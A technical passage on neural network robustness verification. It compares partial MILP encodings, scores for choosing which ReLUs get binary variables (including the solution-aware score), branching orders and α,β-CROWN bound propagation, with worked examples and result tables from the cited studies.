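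In the example, the loop starts with the LP relaxation and its candidate x₁ = x₂ = 1. At this point, ReLU a outputs 2 in both the LP and the network, but ReLU b outputs 1 in the LP and 0 in the network. The loop then encodes b exactly. This lowers the bound to 4, which proves the property without a binary variable for a.

Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2023), in *Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, used counterexamples in this way to find the source of imprecision in DeepPoly, the bound propagation method. According to Liao and colleagues, the method calls a partial MILP repeatedly for the same output neuron and opens more ReLUs each time. Afzal and colleagues report verifying several benchmark instances on which all leading tools failed, but their comparison left out VeriNet, because of a licence problem, and MN-BaB, because it needed a GPU. α,β-CROWN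 also did worse than Marabou in their tests, the reverse of the 2022 competition. They suggest this may be partly because α,β-CROWN had a GPU in the competition. The results are therefore better evidence about verification on ordinary processors than about the best available tools.

According to Liao and colleagues, the loop scales only to networks of about 500 neurons. The set of opened ReLUs keeps growing, so the later programs take a long time to solve, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

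Six years earlier, Ehlers mixed exact and relaxed ReLUs inside a search. His verifier, Planet, uses a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a list of clauses. The SAT solver fixes the states of some ReLUs, and an LP solver checks whether a violation is still possible with the rest relaxed. If no violation is possible, Planet discards every assignment that contains those states.

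In the example, a violation means z ≥ 4.5. Whether b is active or inactive, z can be at most 4, so both linear programs are infeasible and Planet could prove the property without fixing the state of a. Planet also searches for short explanations of each conflict. If it had fixed both ReLUs as active and found no solution, it would then allow the fixed states to be violated at a penalty, to identify a smaller group of states that already conflicts with z ≥ 4.5. Here that group could be b active alone, which also rules out the combination of a inactive and b active.

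Unlike a partial MILP, Planet has no set X chosen in advance. It fixes ReLU states until it has an answer, so it is complete but may have to try all 2ᵏ combinations. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that it also lacked a rule for deciding which ReLU to split first. Much of Planet's advantage seems to have come from its relaxation. On 500 collision avoidance queries, Ehlers found Gurobi too slow to be practical with the plain encoding, but slightly faster than Planet in most cases once he added Planet's linear constraints.

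### Many small programs instead of one large one

A refinement loop puts all its binary variables into the program for the output. The alternative is to solve a small program for each hidden neuron and use the resulting bounds in later layers.

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) introduced LayR, a tool that adds integer variables for only some neurons. LayR starts from bounds computed by interval arithmetic and a second propagation method, then works through the network layer by layer. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by a simple score, adds an integer variable for each of the highest-ranked ones and recomputes their bounds with a MILP that covers only the preceding two or three layers. After the last layer, it can start again from the first with more integer variables and tighter bounds. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes its encoding exact. LayR also handles curved activation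 functions such as the sigmoid, for which each additional integer variable makes the encoding fit the curve more closely.

If each MILP covered all the earlier layers, enough rounds would bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the exact ones. With a short window, the bounds are still sound but this convergence is no longer guaranteed, as with rolling windows.

The next table gives LayR's results for five convolutional networks with both ReLUs and sigmoids. It shows how much LayR narrowed the range of the true class's score relative to the starting bounds, averaged over four images, and the mean refinement time.

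| Dataset | Neurons | After one round | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,966 | 30% (693 s) | 30% (3,044 s) |
| MNIST | 20,962 | 35% (1,947 s) | 57% (12,242 s) |
| MNIST | 21,262 | 46% (1,626 s) | 68% (16,091 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32,082 | 20% (4,000 s) | 30% (14,349 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87,394 | 1% (2,878 s) | 3% (9,214 s) |

The first round usually gave more than half of the total improvement in less than a third of the time. On the largest network, LayR barely improved on the starting bounds. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shorter, two-layer window they used there to keep the programs small.

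On the smallest network, the later rounds did not help, though each took about as long as the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that Gurobi removed most of the added integer variables before starting its search, which would mean that their ranking had not picked the neurons that mattered. They also repeated the refinement using only linear programs, which worked well on the smallest network but did worse than the MILPs on the two deeper MNIST networks.

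LayR took hours per image on most of these networks, and its later programs could contain hundreds of integer variables. Huang and colleagues suggested a finer rule for choosing neurons as one possible improvement.

### The layer-by-layer algorithm

Liao and colleagues kept the idea of solving many small programs but changed what goes into each one. Every program covers all the layers before its target neuron, and the verifier chooses the opened ReLUs separately for each target. Their algorithm works as follows:

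1. Compute the bounds of the first hidden layer with interval arithmetic, which is exact there.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the K unstable ReLUs in earlier layers that matter most for that neuron.
3. Minimise and maximise the neuron's value over the partial MILP in which these K ReLUs are opened.
4. Store the two results as the neuron's activation bounds, and use them in every program for later layers.
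5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer up to the output.

The bounds are sound by induction. If all bounds up to a given layer are valid, the inequalities in the next layer's programs exclude no values that the network can produce, so the new bounds are valid too.

With K = 1, the verifier can encode only one ReLU exactly when it maximises the earlier neuron c = z − 4.5. If it chooses b, it gets the exact upper bound of −0.5, so c's ReLU is inactive in every later program. If it chooses a, the upper bound is 0.5, no better than with the LP relaxation, and later programs have to relax c's ReLU or use a binary variable for it.

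A larger K usually gives tighter bounds but isn't guaranteed to. In the second hidden layer, the K + 1 highest-ranked ReLUs include the K highest-ranked ones, so the bounds can't get worse. But the new bounds can change the ranking for the third layer, so the larger set there may omit a ReLU that the smaller one contained.

### Worst-case cost

With K opened ReLUs, each search solves at most 2ᴷ linear programs for fully fixed states. For a network with N neurons, the layer-by-layer algorithm therefore needs at most 2N · 2ᴷ of them, two searches per neuron. A single full MILP over k unstable ReLUs may need 2ᵏ. The first number is smaller when

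K < k − log₂(2N).

For N = 500, the logarithm is about 10, so K has to be at least 10 below the number of unstable ReLUs. On one MNIST image, Liao and colleagues found 116 unstable ReLUs in just the first two hidden layers of the network with five layers of 100 neurons. A full MILP over these ReLUs has up to 2¹¹⁶ ≈ 8 · 10³⁴ cases. With K = 24 for every neuron, the layer-by-layer algorithm has at most 1.7 · 10¹⁰ cases. As in LP tightening, the verifier can solve the programs for one layer in parallel.

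Both numbers are far above what solvers need in practice. Liao and colleagues open 48 ReLUs for each neuron in the second hidden layer, which allows 2.8 · 10¹⁴ cases. But on another image and the same network, calls across all layers took 0.41 seconds on average and 1.87 seconds at most.

The time per call depends on the size of the input region as well as K. On an MNIST network with six layers of 500 ReLUs, the mean time per call was 1.4 seconds when each pixel could change by up to 0.035, but 44.6 seconds when it could change by up to 0.1. In a larger region, more ReLUs are unstable and their triangles are wider, so the solver can discard fewer cases.

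### Why the hidden layers need good bounds

The layer-by-layer algorithm solves programs for hundreds of hidden neurons, although the query depends only on the output. A verifier could instead skip these programs, use LP bounds for the hidden layers and encode more ReLUs exactly in the output program. Liao and colleagues tested a small version of this choice on the 5 × 100 network. They computed bounds for the third layer twice, once with LP bounds for the second layer and once with bounds from partial MILPs. The partial MILP bounds led to much lower uncertainty in the third layer.

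To see why, let z in the example feed another ReLU with input c = z − 3. The exact upper bound on c is 1, which a partial MILP with b opened finds, while the LP relaxation gives 2. Suppose a later program has to bound the output of this ReLU. With the partial MILP's bound on c, it can show that the output is at most 1 without using a binary variable. With the LP bound, it allows an output of 2 unless it adds its own binary variable for b. Opening c doesn't help, because the error comes from b.

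The same is true of every later neuron that depends on c. Solving one small program for c replaces a binary variable in each of their programs. It also narrows the range of c from [−3, 2] to [−3, 1], which reduces the greatest error of its triangle from 1.2 to 0.75.

The experiment covers one step in one small network, so it supports the method's design without showing how much computation each layer deserves.

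### How many ReLUs to open

For fully connected networks, Liao and colleagues set the number of opened ReLUs by the layer of the target neuron.

| Target layer | Opened ReLUs per neuron |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer 2 | 48 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 21–24 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 11–14 |
| Hidden layer 5 | 6–9 |
| Hidden layer 6 | 3–6 |
| Hidden layer 7 | 2–5 |
| Hidden layer 8 | 1–4 |
| Output | 14–17 |

The number of opened ReLUs falls with depth because the programs grow with every layer. The values were chosen by experiment so that each hidden layer would take about the same time. The output layer gets more opened ReLUs than the last hidden layers because it has few neurons and its bounds determine the answer to the query. Where the table gives a range, the verifier always opens the lower number and adds up to three more only if their estimated effect on the bound exceeds a small threshold.

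The allocation is different for the convolutional network CNN-B-Adv, which has 16,634 ReLUs but few layers. The verifier encodes 200 ReLUs exactly for each neuron in the second layer and none for the third. For the output, it starts with at least 45 and adds more, up to 300, until the best solution found for the partial program (the incumbent) has a margin of about 0.1. It then tries to prove that the margin is positive. A negative incumbent would mean that X, the set of exactly encoded ReLUs, is too small for a proof.

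Solving with such large sets can be slow. On one CIFAR-10 image, the mean time per MILP call was 1 second, but a single call for an output, with about 200 ReLUs encoded exactly, took 609 seconds.

Liao and colleagues chose these settings to balance running time against tightness. For the four smaller MNIST networks, they also wanted to match the running time of Refined β-CROWN. Someone with a different network or time budget would have to tune the settings again.

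### What each additional ReLU gains

Liao and colleagues measured the trade-off for the third layer of the 5 × 100 network on one MNIST image. For each target neuron, they used an exact encoding for between 0 and 29 ReLUs from the first two layers, then for all 116 unstable ones. The last column below shows each setting's share of the total reduction in uncertainty.

| Opened ReLUs | Time | Average uncertainty | Share of the gain |
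|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.761 | 0% |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.371 | 45% |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.077 | 79% |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.001 | 88% |
| 116 | 3,300 s | 0.895 | 100% |

For 24 opened ReLUs, the share is

(1.761 − 1.077) / (1.761 − 0.895) = 0.684 / 0.866 ≈ 79%.

Using about a fifth of the binary variables gave 79% of the improvement in 2% of the time. If the solver did not finish all the programs with 116 binary variables, the exact uncertainty is lower than 0.895 and the true share of the improvement is smaller than 79%.

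The gain per ReLU shrinks steadily, from a 0.058 reduction in average uncertainty for the first opened ReLU to 0.016 for the 24th. The time changes less regularly. It stayed near 16 seconds from the third to the eighth ReLU, roughly doubled between the 24th and the 25th, and grew by about 39% per ReLU from 24 to 29. Opening the remaining 87 multiplied the time by only 9, whereas growth of 39% per ReLU would have multiplied it by more than a trillion. Many of those ReLUs probably matter so little that the solver rarely has to branch on them.

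The best place to stop is therefore just before the curve gets steep, at around 20 to 25 opened ReLUs, which is also where the third-layer settings lie. This curve comes from only one image, and the steep part may be at a different position for others.

### Choosing ReLUs against setting a time limit

A verifier can also save time by solving the full MILP for each neuron with a fixed time limit. Liao and colleagues compared this with partial MILPs for the neurons of a deep layer, using the same earlier-layer bounds for both.

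| Program | Time | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, 1 opened | 14.0 s | 3.233 |
| Partial, 6 opened | 20.9 s | 2.799 |
| Partial, 7 opened | 23.7 s | 2.746 |
| Partial, 8 opened | 26.6 s | 2.695 |
| Full | 21.1 s | 3.348 |
| Full | 106.7 s | 3.108 |
| Full | 406.7 s | 2.800 |
| Full | 606.1 s | 2.737 |

With six opened ReLUs, the partial MILP reached in 21 seconds the uncertainty that the full MILP reached in 407, about 19 times as long. With eight, it was tighter than the full MILP after ten minutes. (The text of the paper credits the 21-second result to seven opened ReLUs, but the accompanying data give six. It also places the comparison at layer 7 of the network with 500 ReLUs, which has only five hidden layers, so the data may come from a deeper network.)

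After 21 seconds, the full MILP's bound was even looser than that of a partial MILP with one binary variable. The full MILP's optimum can't be looser, so the difference comes entirely from the unfinished search. The full MILP has many binary variables to branch on, and splitting on most of them may help as little as splitting on *a* does in the example. The partial MILP has only the binary variables that the verifier selects as likely to matter.

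This leaves open how much of the advantage comes from relaxing the other ReLUs and how much from choosing which ones to split. If the solver were told to branch on the same ReLUs first, a full MILP might produce similar bounds early on and could still improve later. Liao and colleagues tried different branching orders within a partial MILP but report no such test for the full MILP.

The result also held on a larger network, CNN-B-Adv, in a test on one image and one output. The full MILP ran with time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. The partial MILP produced tighter bounds at every limit and was more than ten times faster at better accuracy. It took 252 seconds with 45 opened ReLUs and 306 seconds with 60. These ReLUs were chosen by a ranking based on one LP solution. With the simpler rule of Huang and colleagues, restricted to the layer just before the output, the bound stopped improving at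 a much looser value. The original method used wider windows of two or three layers, so the poor result may be due to the restriction as well as the rule.

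## Choosing which ReLUs get a binary variable

On a real network, a verifier that uses partial MILPs has to choose which ReLUs to open for every neuron it bounds, often from more than a hundred candidates. A poor choice leaves the bound sound but wastes solving time. (Verifiers that add joint constraints over several neurons have to make a similar selection.)

### The gain from opening one ReLU

Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on a target neuron z. The gain of a ReLU n is the amount by which the bound falls when n alone is opened:

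gain(n) = maximum of z in the LP relaxation − maximum of z with only n opened

The gain is never negative. In the two-neuron example, gain(a) = 5 − 5 = 0 and gain(b) = 5 − 4 = 1. For a lower bound, the verifier compares minima instead.

Solving a program with one binary variable takes at most two linear programs, one for each state of the ReLU, but the total becomes too large when there are many candidates. The 5 × 100 test of Liao and colleagues has 116 unstable ReLUs, so computing every gain exactly would take up to 232 linear programs for a single upper bound. Testing every pair of ReLUs would take up to 26,680. Practical rankings use a formula instead.

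### Weight times width

The ranking that Huang and colleagues used in LayR for fully connected layers is

(UB − LB) / Ω · W,

where W is the neuron's weight in the next layer and Ω counts the integer variables it has so far, with Ω = 1 for the plain LP relaxation. In convolutional layers they leave out W. Each round refines the top 20% of neurons in fully connected layers and the top 0.05% in convolutional ones. Dividing by Ω gives other neurons a turn in later rounds. But the formula only halves the score of a ReLU that is already exact, so a wide ReLU could be picked again for no benefit.

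Liao and colleagues adapt the ranking to a specific target by scoring each ReLU in the layer just before z as |W| · (UB − LB), where W is its weight in z. In the example, a scores 2 · 4 = 8 and b scores 1 · 4 = 4, so the verifier gives the binary variable to a and gains nothing.

The score ignores the sign of the weight. If b had weight −5, its score would be 20, even though the LP relaxation already gives such a ReLU its correct output when maximising z. Width is also a poor measure of error. A ReLU with bounds of −0.1 and 10 has a width of 10.1, but its triangle relaxation overestimates the output by at most 0.1. With bounds of −2 and 2, the width is 4, but the error can reach 1.

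### Global scores from branching rules

Branch-and-bound verifiers have to choose a ReLU at every split, and two of their rules provide better scores. BaBSR uses weights and bounds to estimate how much each split would help, then splits the ReLU with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses those estimates only to shortlist ReLUs, then simulates a split on each shortlisted ReLU and compares the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as looking one step ahead.

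Liao and colleagues take a scoring formula from each rule and call the results global scores because they don't depend on any particular solution of the relaxation. They leave out FSB's simulation, so the poor performance of these scores in some tests is not evidence against FSB as a complete branching rule.

The formulas use the slope of the triangle's cap, r = UB / (UB − LB), and an estimate λ of how strongly the ReLU's output affects z. For an upper bound on z, λ is simply the weight W for a ReLU in the layer just before z. For a ReLU p one layer further back, it is

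λ(p) = Σ W_pq · r(q) · λ(q),

where the sum runs over the ReLUs q in the next layer and W_pq is the weight from p to q. The same step can be repeated back to the first layer. Stable ReLUs have r = 1 if always active and r = 0 if always inactive. For a lower bound on z, every λ changes sign.

If β is the constant in the ReLU's weighted sum, the BaBSR version of the score is

| r · LB · max(λ, 0) + max(0, λβ) − r · λβ |.

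The FSB version replaces max(0, λβ) with min(0, λβ). When β = 0, both reduce to

max(λ, 0) · (−LB · UB) / (UB − LB).

The fraction is the triangle's largest error, so the score is that error multiplied by the ReLU's estimated influence. A ReLU that feeds directly into z with a negative weight scores 0. The score also distinguishes a wide triangle from an inaccurate one.

In the example, both triangles have a maximum error of 1, so a scores 2 and b scores 1. The global score still selects the wrong ReLU because it uses the maximum error for both, while in the LP solution only b has any error.

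### Scoring the error in the LP solution

The solution-aware score (SAS) measures the errors that the relaxation actually makes. The verifier first solves the LP relaxation that maximises z. For each ReLU n, let v*(n) be the value entering it in this solution and y*(n) its relaxed output. The error is

e(n) = y*(n) − ReLU(v*(n)) ≥ 0.

For a ReLU in the layer just before z, Liao and colleagues define

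SAS(n) = W · e(n).

At the example's LP solution, x₁ = x₂ = 1, the errors are 0 for a and 1 for b.

| ReLU | Weight × width | Global score | SAS | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only SAS picks b, and here it also predicts both gains exactly. One LP solution gives the scores of all candidates for that bound, but bounding a different target, or bounding the same target from below, requires another LP. The verifier therefore does about as much extra work as in LP tightening. Liao and colleagues consider this extra work negligible compared with solving the MILP that follows. The global score needs no LP solver.

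For one layer, the score never underestimates the gain. If we change only the output of n in the LP solution, from y*(n) to the correct value, the new point satisfies every constraint of the program with n opened, because only z depends on that output. The change lowers z by exactly W · e(n). The maximum of the program with n opened is at least this new value of z, so the bound can't fall by more than SAS(n). If W is negative, the LP solution already has the correct output, and both the score and the gain are 0.

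The same argument works for several ReLUs in this layer at once, because the verifier can correct all their outputs together. The gain from opening a set of them is therefore at most the sum of their scores. In the example, the scores sum to 1, so no choice of binary variables could lower the bound from 5 to less than 4.

When β = 0, the error in the LP solution can't exceed the triangle's greatest error, so for this layer

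gain ≤ SAS ≤ global score.

The global score is then a safe overestimate too, but a looser one. The right-hand inequality can fail for ReLUs further from the target.

### Two layers before the target

For a ReLU p two layers before z, the verifier has to follow the correction through the layer in between. Correcting p lowers its output by e(p). The value entering each ReLU q in the next layer therefore changes by

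d(q) = −W_pq · e(p).

How much the output of q changes depends on where the LP solution has put it. Write W_qz for the weight from q to z and D(q) for the change in q's output. Liao and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If W_qz > 0, the LP solution puts q's output on the cap of its triangle to make z as large as possible. The cap has slope r(q), so D(q) = r(q) · d(q).
- If W_qz < 0 and v*(q) ≥ 0, the LP solution uses the smallest allowed output, which equals v*(q). The output changes with the input but can't fall below 0, so D(q) = max(d(q), −v*(q)).
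- If W_qz < 0 and v*(q) < 0, the output is 0 and rises only if the correction makes the input positive. Then D(q) = max(0, v*(q) + d(q)).

The score is the resulting fall in z:

SAS(p) = −Σ W_qz · D(q).

To test the formula, let z in the example feed another ReLU with input c = z − 3, whose output is the new target. The LP bounds on c are −3 and 2, so r(c) = 0.4. Correcting b lowers c by 1 and the relaxed output of c by 0.4, so SAS(b) = 0.4. The true gain is also 0.4, because opening b lowers the maximum of c from 2 to 1, which lowers the cap at c from 2 to 1.6.

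The global score goes wrong in the other two cases. Suppose p feeds q with weight −1 and q feeds z with weight −1. Both ReLUs have bounds of −1 and 1, there are no constants, and the LP solution has v*(p) = 0. The relaxed output of p is then ½ instead of 0, and correcting it raises the value entering q by ½.

| v*(q) | Change in q's output | SAS(p) | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
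| −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The global score always multiplies by r(q) = ½, the slope of a cap that isn't binding at the LP solution here, so the score can be too high or too low. Liao and colleagues show that the true gain can be twice the global score in a case like the first row.

Their formulas cover only ReLUs one or two layers before the target. The global score also covers earlier layers, but it becomes less reliable with distance because it multiplies in another average slope for each additional layer.

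### The proof for two layers, and a condition on it

The proof again constructs a feasible point for the program with p opened. It keeps every value in the LP solution up to p, corrects p's output, and shifts the inputs and outputs of the next layer by d(q) and D(q). Each weighted sum still holds by construction. In the first case, q moves along the cap of its triangle, and in the other two it ends on the true ReLU. The new point is therefore feasible and its z is lower by SAS(p), so the gain is at most SAS(p). Since the gain is at least 0, so is the score. This isn't obvious from the formula, because a correction can raise z through some middle-layer ReLUs while lowering it through others.

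The argument holds only if the shifted value of q stays within q's activation bounds. This is guaranteed if those bounds came from the LP relaxation or a looser method, but the layer-by-layer algorithm computes them with partial MILPs. For example, a partial MILP may have shown that q can't exceed 2, while correcting p alone would put q at 3 because other ReLUs remain relaxed. The constructed point is then infeasible, so the solver has to find its maximum elsewhere, and the true gain can exceed the score. This exception, which Liao and colleagues don't discuss, can lead to a worse choice of ReLUs but not to an invalid bound.

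Never underestimating the gain is also a weaker property than predicting it well. Change the output in the example to

z = w · ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with w between 1 and 2.

For w > 1, the LP solution is still x₁ = x₂ = 1, so SAS(b) = 1. Giving b a binary variable lowers the bound from 2w + 1 to w + 2, a gain of w − 1. The score equals this gain at w = 2 but is 100 times too high at w = 1.01. It is too high at w = 1.01 because, once b's output is correct at the old solution, the solver can move to x₂ = −1, where the relaxation error is in a's output instead.

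### ReLUs that help only together

At w = 1, opening either ReLU alone gives no gain at all. The output is z = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), and with both ReLUs relaxed,

z ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = 2 + x₁ ≤ 3.

If the verifier opens only a and a is active, the bound is a + b/2 + 1 = 1 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. By symmetry, opening b alone also leaves the bound at 3. Opening both lowers the bound to the exact maximum, 2, so the joint gain is 1 although each ReLU's own gain is 0.

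Even a ranking based on the true single-ReLU gains would therefore give no reason to assign either ReLU a binary variable. Both ReLUs score 4 by weight times width and 1 by the global score. Their SAS scores depend on which LP solution the solver returns, because every input with x₁ = 1 reaches the bound of 3.

| LP solution | SAS(a) | SAS(b) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
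| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to the joint gain of 1, but how that gain is split between the ReLUs is arbitrary. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near-ties cause the same problem. The LP solution is at x₂ = 1 when w = 1.01 and at x₂ = −1 when w = 0.99, so a tiny change in one weight reverses the ranking.

Liao and colleagues conclude that a ReLU with a small SAS is unnecessary. This is justified only when that ReLU is opened on its own. On fully connected networks, Hybrid MILP opens ReLUs beyond its minimum number only if their score exceeds 0.01. If the minimum is one and the LP returns the first solution in the table, Hybrid MILP would open b and leave a closed because a's score is 0, and the bound would stay at 3.

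Solving again after opening b would reveal the problem, because the new optimum is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where a has an error of 1. Refinement around counterexamples chooses its next ReLU this way, but it requires a new MILP after each choice, whereas SAS ranks all the candidates from a single LP solution. Opening several ReLUs at once reduces the risk, since a set of 20 may contain both members of a pair even if they are ranked poorly.

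Davis and colleagues extended FSB's idea to test two successive splits together, which in this example would show the bound falling to 2. To limit the extra work, they shortlist candidates and use the two-step test only near the top of the search tree, where a bad decision affects the most subproblems. They report solving up to 57% more instances than with existing branching rules. They used the test for branch and bound, though, and nobody appears to have tried it for choosing which ReLUs get a binary variable in a partial MILP.

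### How many ReLUs each ranking needs

Liao and colleagues compared SAS, the FSB version of the global score, weight times width, and random choice for selecting ReLUs on CNN-B-Adv. For image 85 of CIFAR-10, they opened between 0 and 30 ReLUs for each neuron in the fourth layer and measured the average uncertainty.

SAS gave the tightest bounds, followed in order by the global score, weight times width, and random choice. With 10 binary variables, SAS gave bounds as tight as the global score did with 22, and with 4 it matched weight times width with 24. In the worst case, each additional binary variable doubles the number of cases to search, so going from 22 to 10 divides that number by 4,096, and going from 24 to 4 divides it by about a million. The savings in running time are much smaller.

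Weight times width could be used only on ReLUs in the layer just before the target, while the other two scores could also be used on other layers. The sixfold reduction may therefore be due as much to the wider choice of layers as to the better formula.

The main plots all come from image 85. An appendix repeats the uncertainty test on image 37, where the global score needed about three times as many ReLUs as SAS. Liao and colleagues say that other images and the individual neurons of the fourth layer show a similar pattern, but they don't report averages across images. Their settings suggest that the fourth layer is the output layer, in which case each average over that layer covers only about ten neurons. The order of the rankings is probably reliable, since it matches the theory and holds for both images. The factors of 2 and 6 are rough estimates for one network.

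They also describe SAS as very close to the true gain, citing the uncertainty plot. The plot shows that SAS selects good sets of ReLUs, but it doesn't compare the score with the gain of any individual ReLU.

### Running time and its variation

The number of opened ReLUs matters mainly because it affects how long the program takes to solve. The test against the full MILP on one output of CNN-B-Adv also included the global score. Every method used the same hidden-layer bounds, computed with SAS, so the methods differed only in the choices made for the output program.

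SAS was faster than the global score at every distance, but by less than one would expect from the ReLU counts. Many ReLUs chosen by the global score don't affect the bound, and for the same reason they add little to the search. Even with the global score, the partial MILPs produced tighter bounds than the full MILP at every time limit. Much of the benefit of restricting the binary variables therefore doesn't depend on having the best ranking, provided the ranking accounts for the signs of the weights and covers more than one layer.

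Running times also varied less with SAS. On the nine outputs for image 85, Liao and colleagues gave binary variables to 14 ReLUs with SAS and 30 with the global score. The average distance to verify was nearly the same (−3.16 and −3.13), and SAS was closer to verification, or further past it, on seven of the nine outputs.

With the global score, the nine programs took between 46.5 and 113 seconds to solve, with a mean of 78.6. The fastest run was on the only output that neither method verified, where the global score gave a distance of 0.726, worse than the 0.639 from SAS. The slowest run gave a bound barely tighter than that of SAS. Liao and colleagues attribute the variation to the unpredictable number of irrelevant ReLUs in the set. Programs with more of them solve faster but give looser bounds.

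They report that SAS had half the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 seconds instead of 19. Lower variance makes it easier to choose one number of opened ReLUs for a whole layer. Nine outputs of one image are too few to estimate how much lower the variance usually is.

### A good set is not a good branching order

Once the verifier has chosen the ReLUs, the MILP solver needs an order in which to branch on them. Liao and colleagues tested whether the rankings also help set this order. Using image 85 again, they selected the ReLUs with SAS in every run and compared Gurobi's adaptive order with two fixed orders, one from SAS and one from the global score. The table gives the distance to verify and the time for two of the four set sizes.

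| Branching order | 45 opened | 60 opened |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's own | 0.384 (252 s) | 0.315 (306 s) |
| SAS | 0.384 (448 s) | 0.355 (971 s) |
| Global score | 0.384 (251 s) | 0.315 (281 s) |

SAS was by far the worst order. Branching order can't change a program's optimum, so the looser bound with 60 opened ReLUs means the solver stopped before finishing.

SAS describes the errors at a single LP solution, which may no longer be feasible or optimal after the first split. In the joint-gain example, with an LP solution at x₂ = 1, the SAS score of a is 0. After a split on b, the active branch has its optimum at x₂ = −1, where the entire error comes from a. A fixed SAS order would put a last in every branch, even this one, where a is the only ReLU worth splitting. The global score doesn't depend on the LP solution, so it remains a reasonable guide throughout the search.

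Solving with the global order was 8% faster than with Gurobi's own order when 60 ReLUs were opened, and no different with 45. This difference, measured on one image, is too small to justify overriding the solver's default. The result for SAS is clearer. A verifier can use SAS to choose which ReLUs to open, but shouldn't give its ranking to the solver as a fixed branching order.

### Recomputing the score at every split

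A branch-and-bound verifier can avoid outdated scores by recomputing them for each subproblem. DRG-BaB, the method in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), does this with a score similar to SAS. It takes the input at which the propagated bound is worst, measures each ReLU's relaxation error at that input, and multiplies that error by the ReLU's coefficient in the bound.

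No LP solver is needed, because the signs of a linear function's coefficients determine a corner of the box where the function is largest. In the two-neuron example, the propagated bound is 3 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both coefficients are positive, so the worst input is x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the scores are again 0 for a and 1 for b.

Li, Song and Li illustrate the method with two ReLUs of equal weight. The first has bounds of −2 and 18, and the second has bounds of −4 and 4. At the worst input their values are 8 and 0, so their errors are 1 and 2, and the second, narrower ReLU is the better one to split. Ranking by width would choose the first, but the global score would also choose the second, because the greatest errors of the two triangles are 1.8 and 2. The example therefore counts against ranking by width but not against BaBSR, the baseline in the experiments.

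Those experiments compared the score, built into α,β-CROWN, with BaBSR and the full FSB rule, including its simulated splits. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
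| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On mean results, the new score beat BaBSR on two networks and lost on the other two, but a few difficult queries dominate these means. On the Wide network, for example, DRG-BaB had a higher mean but a slightly lower median (4 branches against 5). FSB used the fewest branches on every network and was the fastest on three, so simulating the splits was usually worth the extra time.

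Li, Song and Li also tried measuring the errors at the centre of the input region instead of at the worst input. This raised the mean number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide network, but only from 8 to 11 on the Deep one. Where the errors were measured therefore made a substantial difference on the Wide network, even though the score as a whole did worse there than BaBSR.

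## Spending the same time on branch and bound, cuts or multi-neuron constraints

A partial MILP searches a few ReLUs exactly. In the same time, a verifier could instead search far more cases, bounding each one faster, add inequalities that remove false solutions, or bound several neurons together. Some of these methods also depend on choosing a few neurons well.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds a case

α,β-CROWN splits unstable ReLUs into active and inactive cases, much as a MILP solver does, but it bounds each case by bound propagation instead of linear programming. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many cases at once. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 cases, depending on the network.

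The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lines that bound unstable ReLUs from below. The β stands for multipliers, one for each split ReLU. Without these multipliers, the bound for one case of a split would also cover inputs that belong to the other case.

Suppose the weight of b in the two-neuron example were −2 instead of 1, so that z = 2·ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(b). In the case where b is active, bound propagation gives

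z ≤ (a + 2) − 2b = 2 − x₁ + 3x₂,

which reaches 6 at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. But b = −2 at that input, so it doesn't belong to this case. Since b ≥ 0 throughout the case, the verifier can add β·b to the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0, and the bound remains valid:

z ≤ 2 − x₁ + 3x₂ + β·(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 2x₂, which is at most 4, the exact maximum.

Every α from 0 to 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any point. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 20 gradient steps, which usually leaves the bound somewhat looser than the optimum of the linear program. Current implementations also compute the hidden neurons' activation bounds once, before the search, and reuse them in every case, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify*. This saves time but leaves the triangles of the remaining unstable ReLUs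 as wide as they were at the start.

The table shows results for 100 queries on CIFAR-10 Base, a small convolutional network, with a one-hour limit per query. The means include time-outs.

| Method | Mean branches | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR branching with an LP solver | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| β-CROWN | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |
| Full MILP with α-CROWN bounds | 8,523 | 336 s | 3% |
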